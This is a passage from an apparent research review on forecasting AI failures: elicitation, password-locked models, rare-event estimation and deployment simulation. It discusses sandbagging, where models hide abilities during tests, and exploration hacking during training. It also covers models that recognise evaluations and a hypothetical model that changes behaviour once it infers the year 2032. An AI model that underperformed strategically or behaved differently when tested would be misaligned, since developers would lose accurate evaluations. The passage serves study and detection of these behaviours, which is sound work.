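where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the i-th of the cloud's main axes. A cloud that varies equally along ten axes has a ratio of 10. If the variance is 91 along one axis and 1 along each of the other nine, the ratio is only 1.2. Chou and colleagues mainly use a related measure, effective dimension, which gives more weight to the points that matter for separating categories. They combine it with a measure called utility, which is low when a network has compressed the clouds without making the categories easier to separate.

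Chou and colleagues trained networks on ten categories of small photographs under many different settings, then froze each network and trained a new output layer to sort its activations into 100 other categories. Networks with similar accuracy on the original categories could differ widely in accuracy on the new ones, and those with low effective dimension and utility tended to do worse. An earlier workshop version, *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry*, also links compressed clouds of activations to poor results on new categories. The researchers suggest these networks rely on a narrow set of features specialized for the original categories.

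The researchers then tested the pattern on 20 published network designs, each available with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights are more accurate on ImageNet, the photographs used in training. For each design, the researchers predicted that the weights with higher effective dimension and utility would do better on nine other image collections. They made no prediction if the two measures disagreed or the differences were too small. Their predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time.

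That baseline is weak, because a rule that is right 37% of the time would do better if reversed. The paper's detailed results cover 14 designs, and the geometric measures favoured the older weights in 13 of them. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The geometric measures did better only because they correctly favoured the newer weights for the remaining design. The prediction was still informative, because nobody would have known in advance to prefer the older weights. But 14 designs, eight of them from one family, are too few to show how well it would work elsewhere.

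Chou and colleagues' method needs only the network and labelled images from familiar categories, so it can make a forecast before anyone has chosen the new categories. Like the attention patterns that predicted which rule a parenthesis network had learned, their measures compare networks and can't identify which new images a network will misclassify. They also apply only to new categories. When the researchers kept the original categories but added noise, fog or other distortions to the images, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

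Other researchers use geometric scores to choose between checkpoints, versions of a network saved during training. *TopoGeoScore* (2026) ranks them by expected robustness using only labelled data from the original source, while *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) ranks them without labels.

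## What capability elicitation says about where a model will fail

Most of the methods covered so far, including geometry, predict how a model will do when it is run in one particular way. With another prompt, more time or better tools, the same model often solves problems it failed before. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a failure comes from the model itself or from how people ran it, and can find out through capability elicitation, the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can.

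### Three causes of the same failure

A model that gets every question in a chemistry test wrong may be unable to answer them. It may also be able to answer them but fail because of a poor prompt, such as one that demands a one-word reply with no working. Or it may have the ability but not show it, which researchers call sandbagging when the underperformance is strategic.

When a model scores zero on a test, the forecast depends on the cause. A model that lacks the ability will keep failing after release. A badly prompted model will fail for customers who reuse the prompt but may succeed for those who find a better one. If a model underperforms only in tests, its test failures are a poor guide to its behaviour after release. A developer who takes them as proof that the model can't do something dangerous may release it with too few safeguards.

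*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across typical inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to give such responses, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the capability. For translating single French words, a prompt asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French–English dictionary isn't.

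### Why failures don't prove inability

One genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but no number of failures shows that it can't. If the chance of success on each attempt is p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With p at 0.5%, a tester who makes 100 attempts has a 61% chance of seeing only failures. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.3%. An attacker who can check each result and try again is therefore almost certain to succeed on a problem where a user who asks once will almost certainly see the model fail.

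A run of failures gives only an upper limit on p, the model's chance of succeeding on one attempt. After 100 failures in a row, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3%, and after 1,000 failures, below about 0.3%. Neither limit applies to a prompt or tool the tester didn't try.

A single success may be luck. Someone who guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) therefore counts a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two separate runs.

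Extra attempts don't fix every failure. *CurveShift* (2026) compares older and newer agents on hard problems, and counts a problem as solved by an older agent if any of its ten attempts succeeded. Like the carry adder, the older agents gained little from the extra attempts, and the newer agents still did better. The paper concludes that the older agents' failures were systematic.

### Ways to get more out of a model

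The easiest way to elicit a capability is to write a better prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples. A developer can also let the model reason for longer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that one version of the model scored 25.3% on MathArena Apex 2025, a mathematics benchmark, and 65.6% when only its reasoning effort was increased. Extra effort made little difference on tests where it already scored near the top.

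Agents also depend on a scaffold, the program around the model that runs its commands and returns the results. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a simple scaffold to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. The model solved about 33% of them, compared with 62.2% when run in the best public scaffold known to use it.

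Like the French dictionary, a scaffold can supply ability that the model itself lacks. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), the stronger model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote scaffolds for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The smaller model's accuracy averaged 71.1% when Opus put little effort into the scaffold and 85.6% when it put in the most. Some of that gain may come from Opus's ability rather than GPT-5.4-mini's. This matters less for predicting failures, because customers will use the model and scaffold together, but the result then describes the pair rather than the model alone.

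Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, is the strongest elicitation method. Its results are also the hardest to interpret, because it may teach the model an ability instead of revealing one it already had. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), research has found that elicitation methods can improve performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would.

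### Tests on models with a known hidden ability

Nobody can check whether an elicitation method finds all of an ordinary model's abilities, because nobody knows what they all are. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by building models whose abilities they knew. They trained a strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password. The model's performance with the password showed how much there was to recover.

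On coding and mathematics, fine-tuning on four good demonstrations worked almost as well as fine-tuning on 512. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries less information than a full solution. Demonstrations from a mediocre model recovered only part of the ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and needs no demonstrations, worked when the locked model was sometimes right by default. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a system so weak that it gave few correct answers to reward.

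These are historical results on small models, and later work complicates them. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and direct edits to a model's activations on two kinds of purpose-built model, using multiple-choice and coding tasks. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), it found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities but editing activations could not. Only fine-tuning worked on the coding tasks.

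That ranking did not hold in later studies. Le and colleagues used a different way of editing activations on eleven password-locked models and recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did, but their method failed on the other kind of lock. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, retested the models from *The Elicitation Game*. On the two password-locked models, putting five worked examples in the prompt gave 51% and 58% accuracy, while standard fine-tuning on a small number of demonstrations averaged between 18% and 39%. On the models with the other kind of lock, fine-tuning did better than the examples. A tester who relied on one method could therefore have reported that a model lacked an ability that another method would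 have revealed.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, asked a team to work out which of five models were underperforming. Changing the prompt did not reliably restore full performance. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored it in every underperforming model, but sometimes improved the normal models too, in two cases by 10 percentage points. A gain after training therefore shows that the original score was below the model's limit, but it doesn't show why.

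Purpose-built models may also be too easy a test. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that when a few prompts are enough to reveal a model's hidden ability, the result is evidence more of the model's weakness than of the method's strength. They therefore built a more resistant model. Reinforcement learning has a further weakness. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) warns that a model could recognize the purpose of its training and avoid showing the ability that training is meant to reward.

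### Predicting when an ability will appear

Elicitation can also support forecasts about models that don't exist yet. On some tasks, language models score no better than chance until they reach a certain level of general skill, then start to improve. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict that level using only models that had not reached it.

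They measured general skill by pretraining loss L, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Fine-tuning made improvement begin in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved the starting point further. They described this with

$$\text{performance} = A\,\max(E(D)-L,\,0)+B, \qquad E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

D is the number of fine-tuning examples. Performance stays at the floor B until the loss falls below E(D), then rises at a rate set by A. After fitting the curve to fine-tuned models, the researchers set D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. E(D) then gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

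They fitted the curve with versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, then checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true starting point, the margin they had set for success. By leaving out the most advanced small models, they measured how far ahead the method could see:

| Benchmark | Training compute at which the ability appeared, relative to the models used for the forecast |
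|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

These are held-out predictions about larger models, though the paper also compares alternative formulas on the same four benchmarks, so the benchmarks may have influenced the choice of formula. On GSM8K, one forecast missed the margin, although the forecasts on either side of it succeeded. Snell and colleagues also predicted that models in the Llama 2 family would begin to solve APPS, a hard coding benchmark, at about 325 billion parameters. Nobody can check that prediction, because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

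In effect, the forecast is that every model above a certain loss will fail at a kind of task. This holds only for ordinary prompting, because the method depends on some of those models succeeding after fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that was already there or speeds up its development.

### Comparing forecasts with later scores

Pimpale and colleagues forecast agents' benchmark scores in two steps. First, they fitted a straight line to predict a leading model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of answers, from its release date. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve to predict the model's benchmark score from that rating. On past question-answering benchmarks, the method's typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores from the release date alone.

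Because scaffolds matter so much, they forecast two January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified: 54% with their simple scaffold and 87% with the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites a published score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is 6 points below the higher forecast, whereas assuming no progress beyond 62.2% would have given an error of almost 19 points. The comparison is loose, since another system may have scored higher and Opus 4.6 used far more reasoning than the models behind the forecast. It also doesn't test the 54% forecast, which would require running a 2026 model in the simple 2025 scaffold.

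A single good result is also weak evidence that the method works in general. Pimpale and colleagues forecast when agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. Their 95% range ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so few outcomes could have refuted it.

AI models' cybersecurity capability has grown faster than AISI estimated. AISI tracks a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that the leading models' horizon was doubling every eight months. It cut that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded the earlier projections.

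Part of the error came from elicitation, because AISI had limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task. *More compute, more capability*, a later AISI analysis, found that with 50 million tokens, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper and the horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI also found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. This supports the forecast that under a tight token limit, failures will fall mainly on the longest tasks. Raising the limit will remove many of those failures.

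### How often more elicitation overturns a failure

One way to test a prediction that a model will fail at a task is to try harder to get the same model to succeed. McFadyen and colleagues did this with six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They raised token limits well above the usual level and let the models submit answers repeatedly. In half the runs, the model was told whether each answer was right.

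The table covers the four benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring. The last three columns are approximate because they are calculated from the average gains and ratios that McFadyen and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Gain from raising the usual token limit | Right on first submission | Right on any submission | First failures overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 points | 53% | 68% | 31% |
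| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 points | 55% | 65% | 23% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 points | 24% | 42% | 23% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 points | 58% | 64% | 15% |

About one in seven to one in three first failures therefore did not reflect inability. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the token limit alone changed almost nothing, so a tester who tried only that might have concluded that the model had reached its limit. But when allowed further submissions, the model corrected nearly a third of its first failures. The two software benchmarks show small gains in the second column because their usual token limits are already high.

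These figures overstate what an ordinary user would gain. A run counts as a success if any submission was right, even if the model later changed its answer. Feedback also raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points when models were told whether they were right and 9.3 when they weren't. Some of that difference may come from models working through plausible guesses.

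However, these methods were simple and general, so a more determined effort would probably overturn more findings that a model can't do a task. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when models used 10 million tokens or more. Newer models also gained more from extra compute than older ones, so a test with a fixed compute budget is likely to become a worse guide to what models can't do as they improve.

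Some failures persisted under elicitation. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with graded scores, all six models stopped improving within the usual token limit. This is evidence that they had reached a limit under this kind of elicitation, although repeated submissions still produced some better answers.

### What a claim of inability needs

Nobody seems to have counted how many published claims of inability later proved wrong, and many are too vague to check. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was on. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any experiments, so their audit doesn't show how many of the conclusions would change.

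A developer who wants others to rely on a claim about where a model will fail should name the model version, prompts, tools, token limit and number of attempts it covers. The developer should also show that success has stopped rising as the token limit grows, and that different methods, including fine-tuning on correct demonstrations, give consistent results. Such fine-tuning may be impossible for tasks that no person can demonstrate.

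The developer can check the elicitation procedure by running it on a model of similar strength that is known to have a hidden ability. If the procedure doesn't recover that ability, its failure to find an ability in the real model is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Even a careful claim only sets an upper limit on the chance of success. After 3,000 independent failures in a row, a developer can be 95% confident that the chance per attempt is below 0.1%. An attacker with 1,000 attempts could still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that the attacker's chance is below 5%, the developer would need about 58,000 independent failures in a row.

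## Forecasting how often rare failures will occur

Passing every test puts only an upper limit on a model's failure rate, and that limit can be far too loose for a widely used model. Even 10,000 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of almost 0.03%, which would mean almost 300,000 failures a day at a billion daily requests. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), a reliable direct estimate of a one-in-100,000 probability may take about a million samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that replaying past conversations with a new model has the same weakness, because it loses resolution when events are rare enough.

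Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rates that ordinary testing can't measure. These methods produce frequency forecasts, not location forecasts.

### Near misses

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a customer-service chatbot will ever answer in rhyme without being asked. The developer tests 1,000 messages, gets one answer to each, and sees no rhymes. But the chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same messages might produce rhymes if tested again. One message may have a 1% chance of producing a rhyme, and another a one-in-a-billion chance.

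Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p. A tester can estimate it by running the same query many times and counting how often the behaviour occurs. If the behaviour is to output one exact sentence, a single run is enough, because the tester can multiply the probabilities the model gives to the sentence's tokens.

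Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from these probabilities. The worst-query risk is the highest p among all the queries a deployed model will receive. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once when the model answers each of n queries once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

As with repeated attempts at one task, the aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is risky.

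### Extending a straight line

The forecast of the worst-query risk has four steps. The first converts each p into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Elicitation probabilities can differ by many powers of ten but can't go above 1. The score has no upper or lower limit, so it can follow a straight line. A probability of 1% has a score of −1.53, and a probability of 37% has a score of about 0.

In the second step, the forecaster ranks the test queries by score and estimates S, the share of all queries that would score higher than each one. With 1,000 test queries, S is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score, 2 in 1,000 for the next, and so on. In the third step, the forecaster takes the ten highest scores and fits a line to them:

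$$\ln S = a\psi + b$$

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Finally, the forecaster extends the line. The riskiest of n queries should have roughly the score that one query in n exceeds, so setting S to 1/n gives its forecast score Q:

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

The formula printed in Jones and colleagues' paper has the wrong sign in front of b. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the correct version in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The forecast probability is then $p = e^{-e^{-Q}}$.

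Suppose the chatbot's ten highest scores give a = −3 and b = −11.5.

| Number of messages | Forecast score of the riskiest | Its chance of producing a rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −0.76 | 12% |
| 100,000 | 0.00 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.77 | 63% |

The developer's test suggests that the chatbot almost never rhymes, but the forecast is that one message in a million will make it rhyme more than half the time. The forecast doesn't indicate what that message will contain, because it uses only the test messages' scores. Swapping the messages' texts without moving the scores would not change the forecast.

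The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, $\ln S$ is close to a straight line at high values. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores are of this type. They do not prove this, but they support it by checking the forecasts and by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training.

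### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries on each topic. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against the results for much larger sets. They tested two Claude models from 2024, both before and after safety training. Their baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

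The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line did better on all three, but an error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. The line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates matter because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

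The size of the test made a large difference. In forecasts for 10,000 queries, the line did slightly worse than the bell curve with 100 test queries (2.15 against 2.10), but much better with 1,000 (1.29 against 2.03).

Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence per topic, although a model could word the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest p would exceed 50%.

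They also forecast how system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a model, would affect the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. The line's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, and the bell curve's by 0.12. When no test prompt had made the model prefer the bad option, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the two errors were closer together, at 0.14 and 0.18.

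None of these forecasts covered a deployment more than about 1,000 times the size of the test, because checking a larger one would have cost too much. Forecasting a billion queries from a test of 1,000 means extrapolating a thousand times further. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, whereas real users may change what they ask once a model is released.

### Where the forecast goes wrong

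Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the error in the forecast of the highest score has three main parts:

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} \approx T + C - G$$

T comes from chance. The ten highest scores differ from one random test to the next, so the line would be slightly wrong even if the true relationship were perfectly straight. T has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale. With ten scores, T tends to make the forecast too high, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low.

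C comes from curvature. The forecast is too low if the highest scores rise faster than the line, and too high if they level off. G appears when deployment includes a rare, risky kind of query that the test set happened to miss, and it always lowers the forecast.

Schwarzer and Niekum then tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about one-sixtieth of the highest probability among 2,050 others, even though that second set was only about eight times as large.

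A better formula can't fully solve this problem. Suppose two chatbots behave identically except on messages in Cornish, which one answers normally and the other always answers in rhyme. If one message in 100,000 is in Cornish, a test of 1,000 messages has a 99% chance of containing none, while a million messages after release will include about ten. If the test contains none, the two chatbots get the same scores, so any forecaster who sees only those scores must make the same forecast for both and will be wrong about at least one. Garg and colleagues' flu example, in which two clinics have identical symptoms but different illnesses, shows a similar limit on estimating accuracy without labels.

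### Training a model to be forecastable

Schwarzer and Niekum improve forecasts by changing the model instead of the forecaster. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the deployment's highest risk scores from the test set, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the error. This training could make the forecast more accurate by making the model as risky as predicted. When the researchers trained without a safeguard and kept the same split throughout, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore uses only the parts of each adjustment that would lower a risk score.

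They tested the method on a password game, in which users try to make a model reveal a secret password contained in its instructions. Most prompts were moderately effective, and 0.32% were much stronger. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of the strong ones, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. For passwords left out of training, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to lower its risk, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, cut the error by a factor of less than 6.

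The method's advantage was smaller for an agent that had to reach a goal while avoiding traps. The method cut the error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training for a higher reward cut it by a factor of 15. Adding a correction to the forecasts raised these factors to 52 and 26, respectively.

Part of the gain in the password game also comes from squeezing the scores closer together, which reduces the error without making the line straighter. In a harder version of the game, Schwarzer and Niekum estimated how much of the gain would remain without this effect. By that estimate, the main method made the squared error five times larger than before training. A version of the training that limits how far the scores can move cut the error by a factor of 4.4, or 3.5 without the squeezing. It also cut the error on toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of about 3.

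The training requires risk scores for input sets as large as a deployment, so it is most useful to a developer who must make many forecasts from small tests. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it on new sets of inputs, but only of the kinds used in training. A forecast for the rhyming chatbot can still be wrong if the training sets include no Cornish messages.

### Importance sampling

A tester who suspects what causes a failure can look for it more efficiently. Importance sampling draws inputs from a source in which failures are common, then corrects for how unusual those inputs are in the original source. If q(x) is an input's probability in the new source and P(x) is its probability in the original one, each failure gets a weight of P(x)/q(x).

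Suppose the chatbot rhymes only when a message mentions haddock, and then only half the time. If one message in 100,000 mentions haddock, the chatbot rhymes in response to one message in 200,000. A tester writes 1,000 messages, half of which mention haddock but which are otherwise typical, and sees about 250 rhymes. Haddock messages are 50,000 times as common in this test as in real use, so the tester counts each rhyme as 1/50,000 of a rhyme. The estimated rate is 250/50,000 divided by 1,000, or one in 200,000. With ordinary messages, the tester would have needed hundreds of thousands to see a few rhymes.

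The weakness is that someone has to discover that haddock triggers the rhyming. If the chatbot also rhymes in Cornish and the new source contains almost no Cornish, the estimate will probably miss those failures.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this approach on language models with one, two and four layers. They call the general problem low probability estimation, which means estimating the probability of a precisely defined event, for a given model and a precisely defined source of inputs, when the event is too rare to estimate by ordinary sampling. They used a harmless event, in which the model's most likely next token was a particular token chosen in advance. The inputs came from eight artificial sources, such as random English words or random pieces of computer code.

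The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

They tried two forms of importance sampling. One raises the probability of each input token according to how much it tends to increase the target token's logit. The other starts from a random input and changes one token at a time, favouring changes that increase the logit. The second can detect when two tokens matter only in combination, and it worked better on the larger models.

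They compared these with activation extrapolation, which doesn't look for failing inputs. The best version runs the model on ordinary inputs and records the activations just before the output. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) compared this to seeing a red triangle and a blue circle and also considering a blue triangle and a red circle. With n runs there are n² combinations, so 65,000 runs yield over four billion. The estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the target token. This assumes the two parts are independent, but the method only ensures they are uncorrelated.

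Averaged over the eight sources, both forms of importance sampling were more accurate than activation extrapolation, which still clearly beat ordinary sampling. A simpler form of extrapolation, based on a bell curve, was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. The results varied a lot between sources. The tokens in each source were independent of one another, unlike those in real text, so it is unclear how well the ranking would hold for real requests.

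Importance sampling over inputs finds some failing inputs, but it does not predict where other failures will occur, and the inputs it finds may share no pattern that anyone can describe.

### Rare answers to a single request

Wu and Hilton studied how often a random input leads to a given output. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (ICML 2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues kept the request fixed and studied how often random sampling leads to a harmful answer. Testing only one answer per request can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, only 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one.

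The second figure is reliable only if the judge, another language model that decided which answers were harmful, was very accurate. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once, even if every answer were safe. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

They estimate these probabilities with importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to make the behaviour more common, collect answers from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and helped most when the behaviour was rare. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on models whose weights are private.

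A low probability of failure on one request doesn't guarantee a low probability on similar ones, so an accurate estimate for one wording can be useless as a forecast for another. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to get around the safety training. For one request, the probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million, but for its riskiest rewording the probability was 28%.

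They also used the estimates to forecast the highest probability among new requests, with good results. But they split the reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both the test and the simulated deployment. The deployment was also only 2.3 times as large as the test, so this forecast was much easier than those of Jones and colleagues.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend the outputs of a safety-trained model with those of a less safe version that fails often. As the safety-trained model's share of the blend increases, the logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly along a straight line, which they extend to estimate the rate for that model alone. They tested the estimates on requests to which the model gave no harmful answer in 100 attempts. Some of these requests produced a harmful answer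 within 100,000 attempts, and the estimates separated them from the rest better than importance sampling did. Ordinary sampling needed up to 30 times as many answers to do as well. The test covered one model with 4 billion parameters and measured how well the estimates rank requests, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimated rates are.

### Matching sampling by analysing the network

Importance sampling doesn't work if nobody can find a failing input. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input into seemingly random digits. Finding an input that produces one particular output is practically impossible, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero. But anyone who knows that the model computes a hash can treat its output as random and calculate the probability directly.

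Hilton gives the more worrying example of a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. To trigger the change, a tester would have to write documents realistic enough for the model to infer that date. Analysing the network might reveal the change without such documents.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, now concentrates on this approach. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain. Suppose analysis shows that a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, so that the catastrophe has a probability of $10^{-18}$. A researcher could establish this by measuring each event separately, with about three million samples in all. Measuring the catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples.

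ARC conjectures that, for every type of network, there is a method that can estimate a particular network's average output from a short explanation of its structure, at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. The method must be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. For example, if a network outputs 1 on 100 random inputs, a statistician would infer that it nearly always outputs 1, but a mechanistic method would count only those 100 cases unless it had a structural reason to expect the same result elsewhere. This rule is meant to catch models that would fail only on inputs nobody has tried.

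The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, with random weights. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the approximate distribution of the activations layer by layer, without running the network on any input. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With the computation needed for N samples, it also sometimes came within 30% of the true probability of events 100 times rarer than one in N.

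The method doesn't yet work on trained networks, because training creates patterns that its approximations leave out. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on a network with only 432 parameters from *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny trained networks. For trained transformers, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) still relies on sampling, but it samples the model's activations instead of its text.

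*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of ARC's researchers, describes the hope of estimating a model's rate of catastrophic failure without any examples of such failures, then training the model to lower that estimate. ARC expects the explanations behind these estimates to be as large as the networks and possibly as hard for people to understand. Even if the approach succeeds, a developer could have an accurate estimate of the failure rate but no readable description of the inputs that cause the failures.

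## Simulating a deployment before release

Many failures are common enough that a developer can count them instead of extrapolating from near misses. A behaviour that occurs in one reply in 5,000 will occur about 20 times in 100,000 replies. The count is a good forecast only if the 100,000 requests resemble the ones users will send after release. Developers often test new models on prompts chosen for their difficulty, so the failure rates are a poor guide to rates in ordinary use.

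Deployment simulation uses real conversations instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI tried the method on its GPT-5 series.

### The five steps

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
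2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet described.
4. The researchers fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour they want to track, including any the audit found. A grader is a language model with written instructions for recognizing the behaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

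The simulation forecasts how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur, but not which inputs will trigger it. Because the same grader produces both the predicted and observed rates, the two can match even if the grader misses half the cases each time. The simulation also covers only one reply per conversation, though simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

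Models also rarely mistake real conversations for tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test would therefore be less likely to distort the forecast.

### Three hypotheses about GPT-5.4

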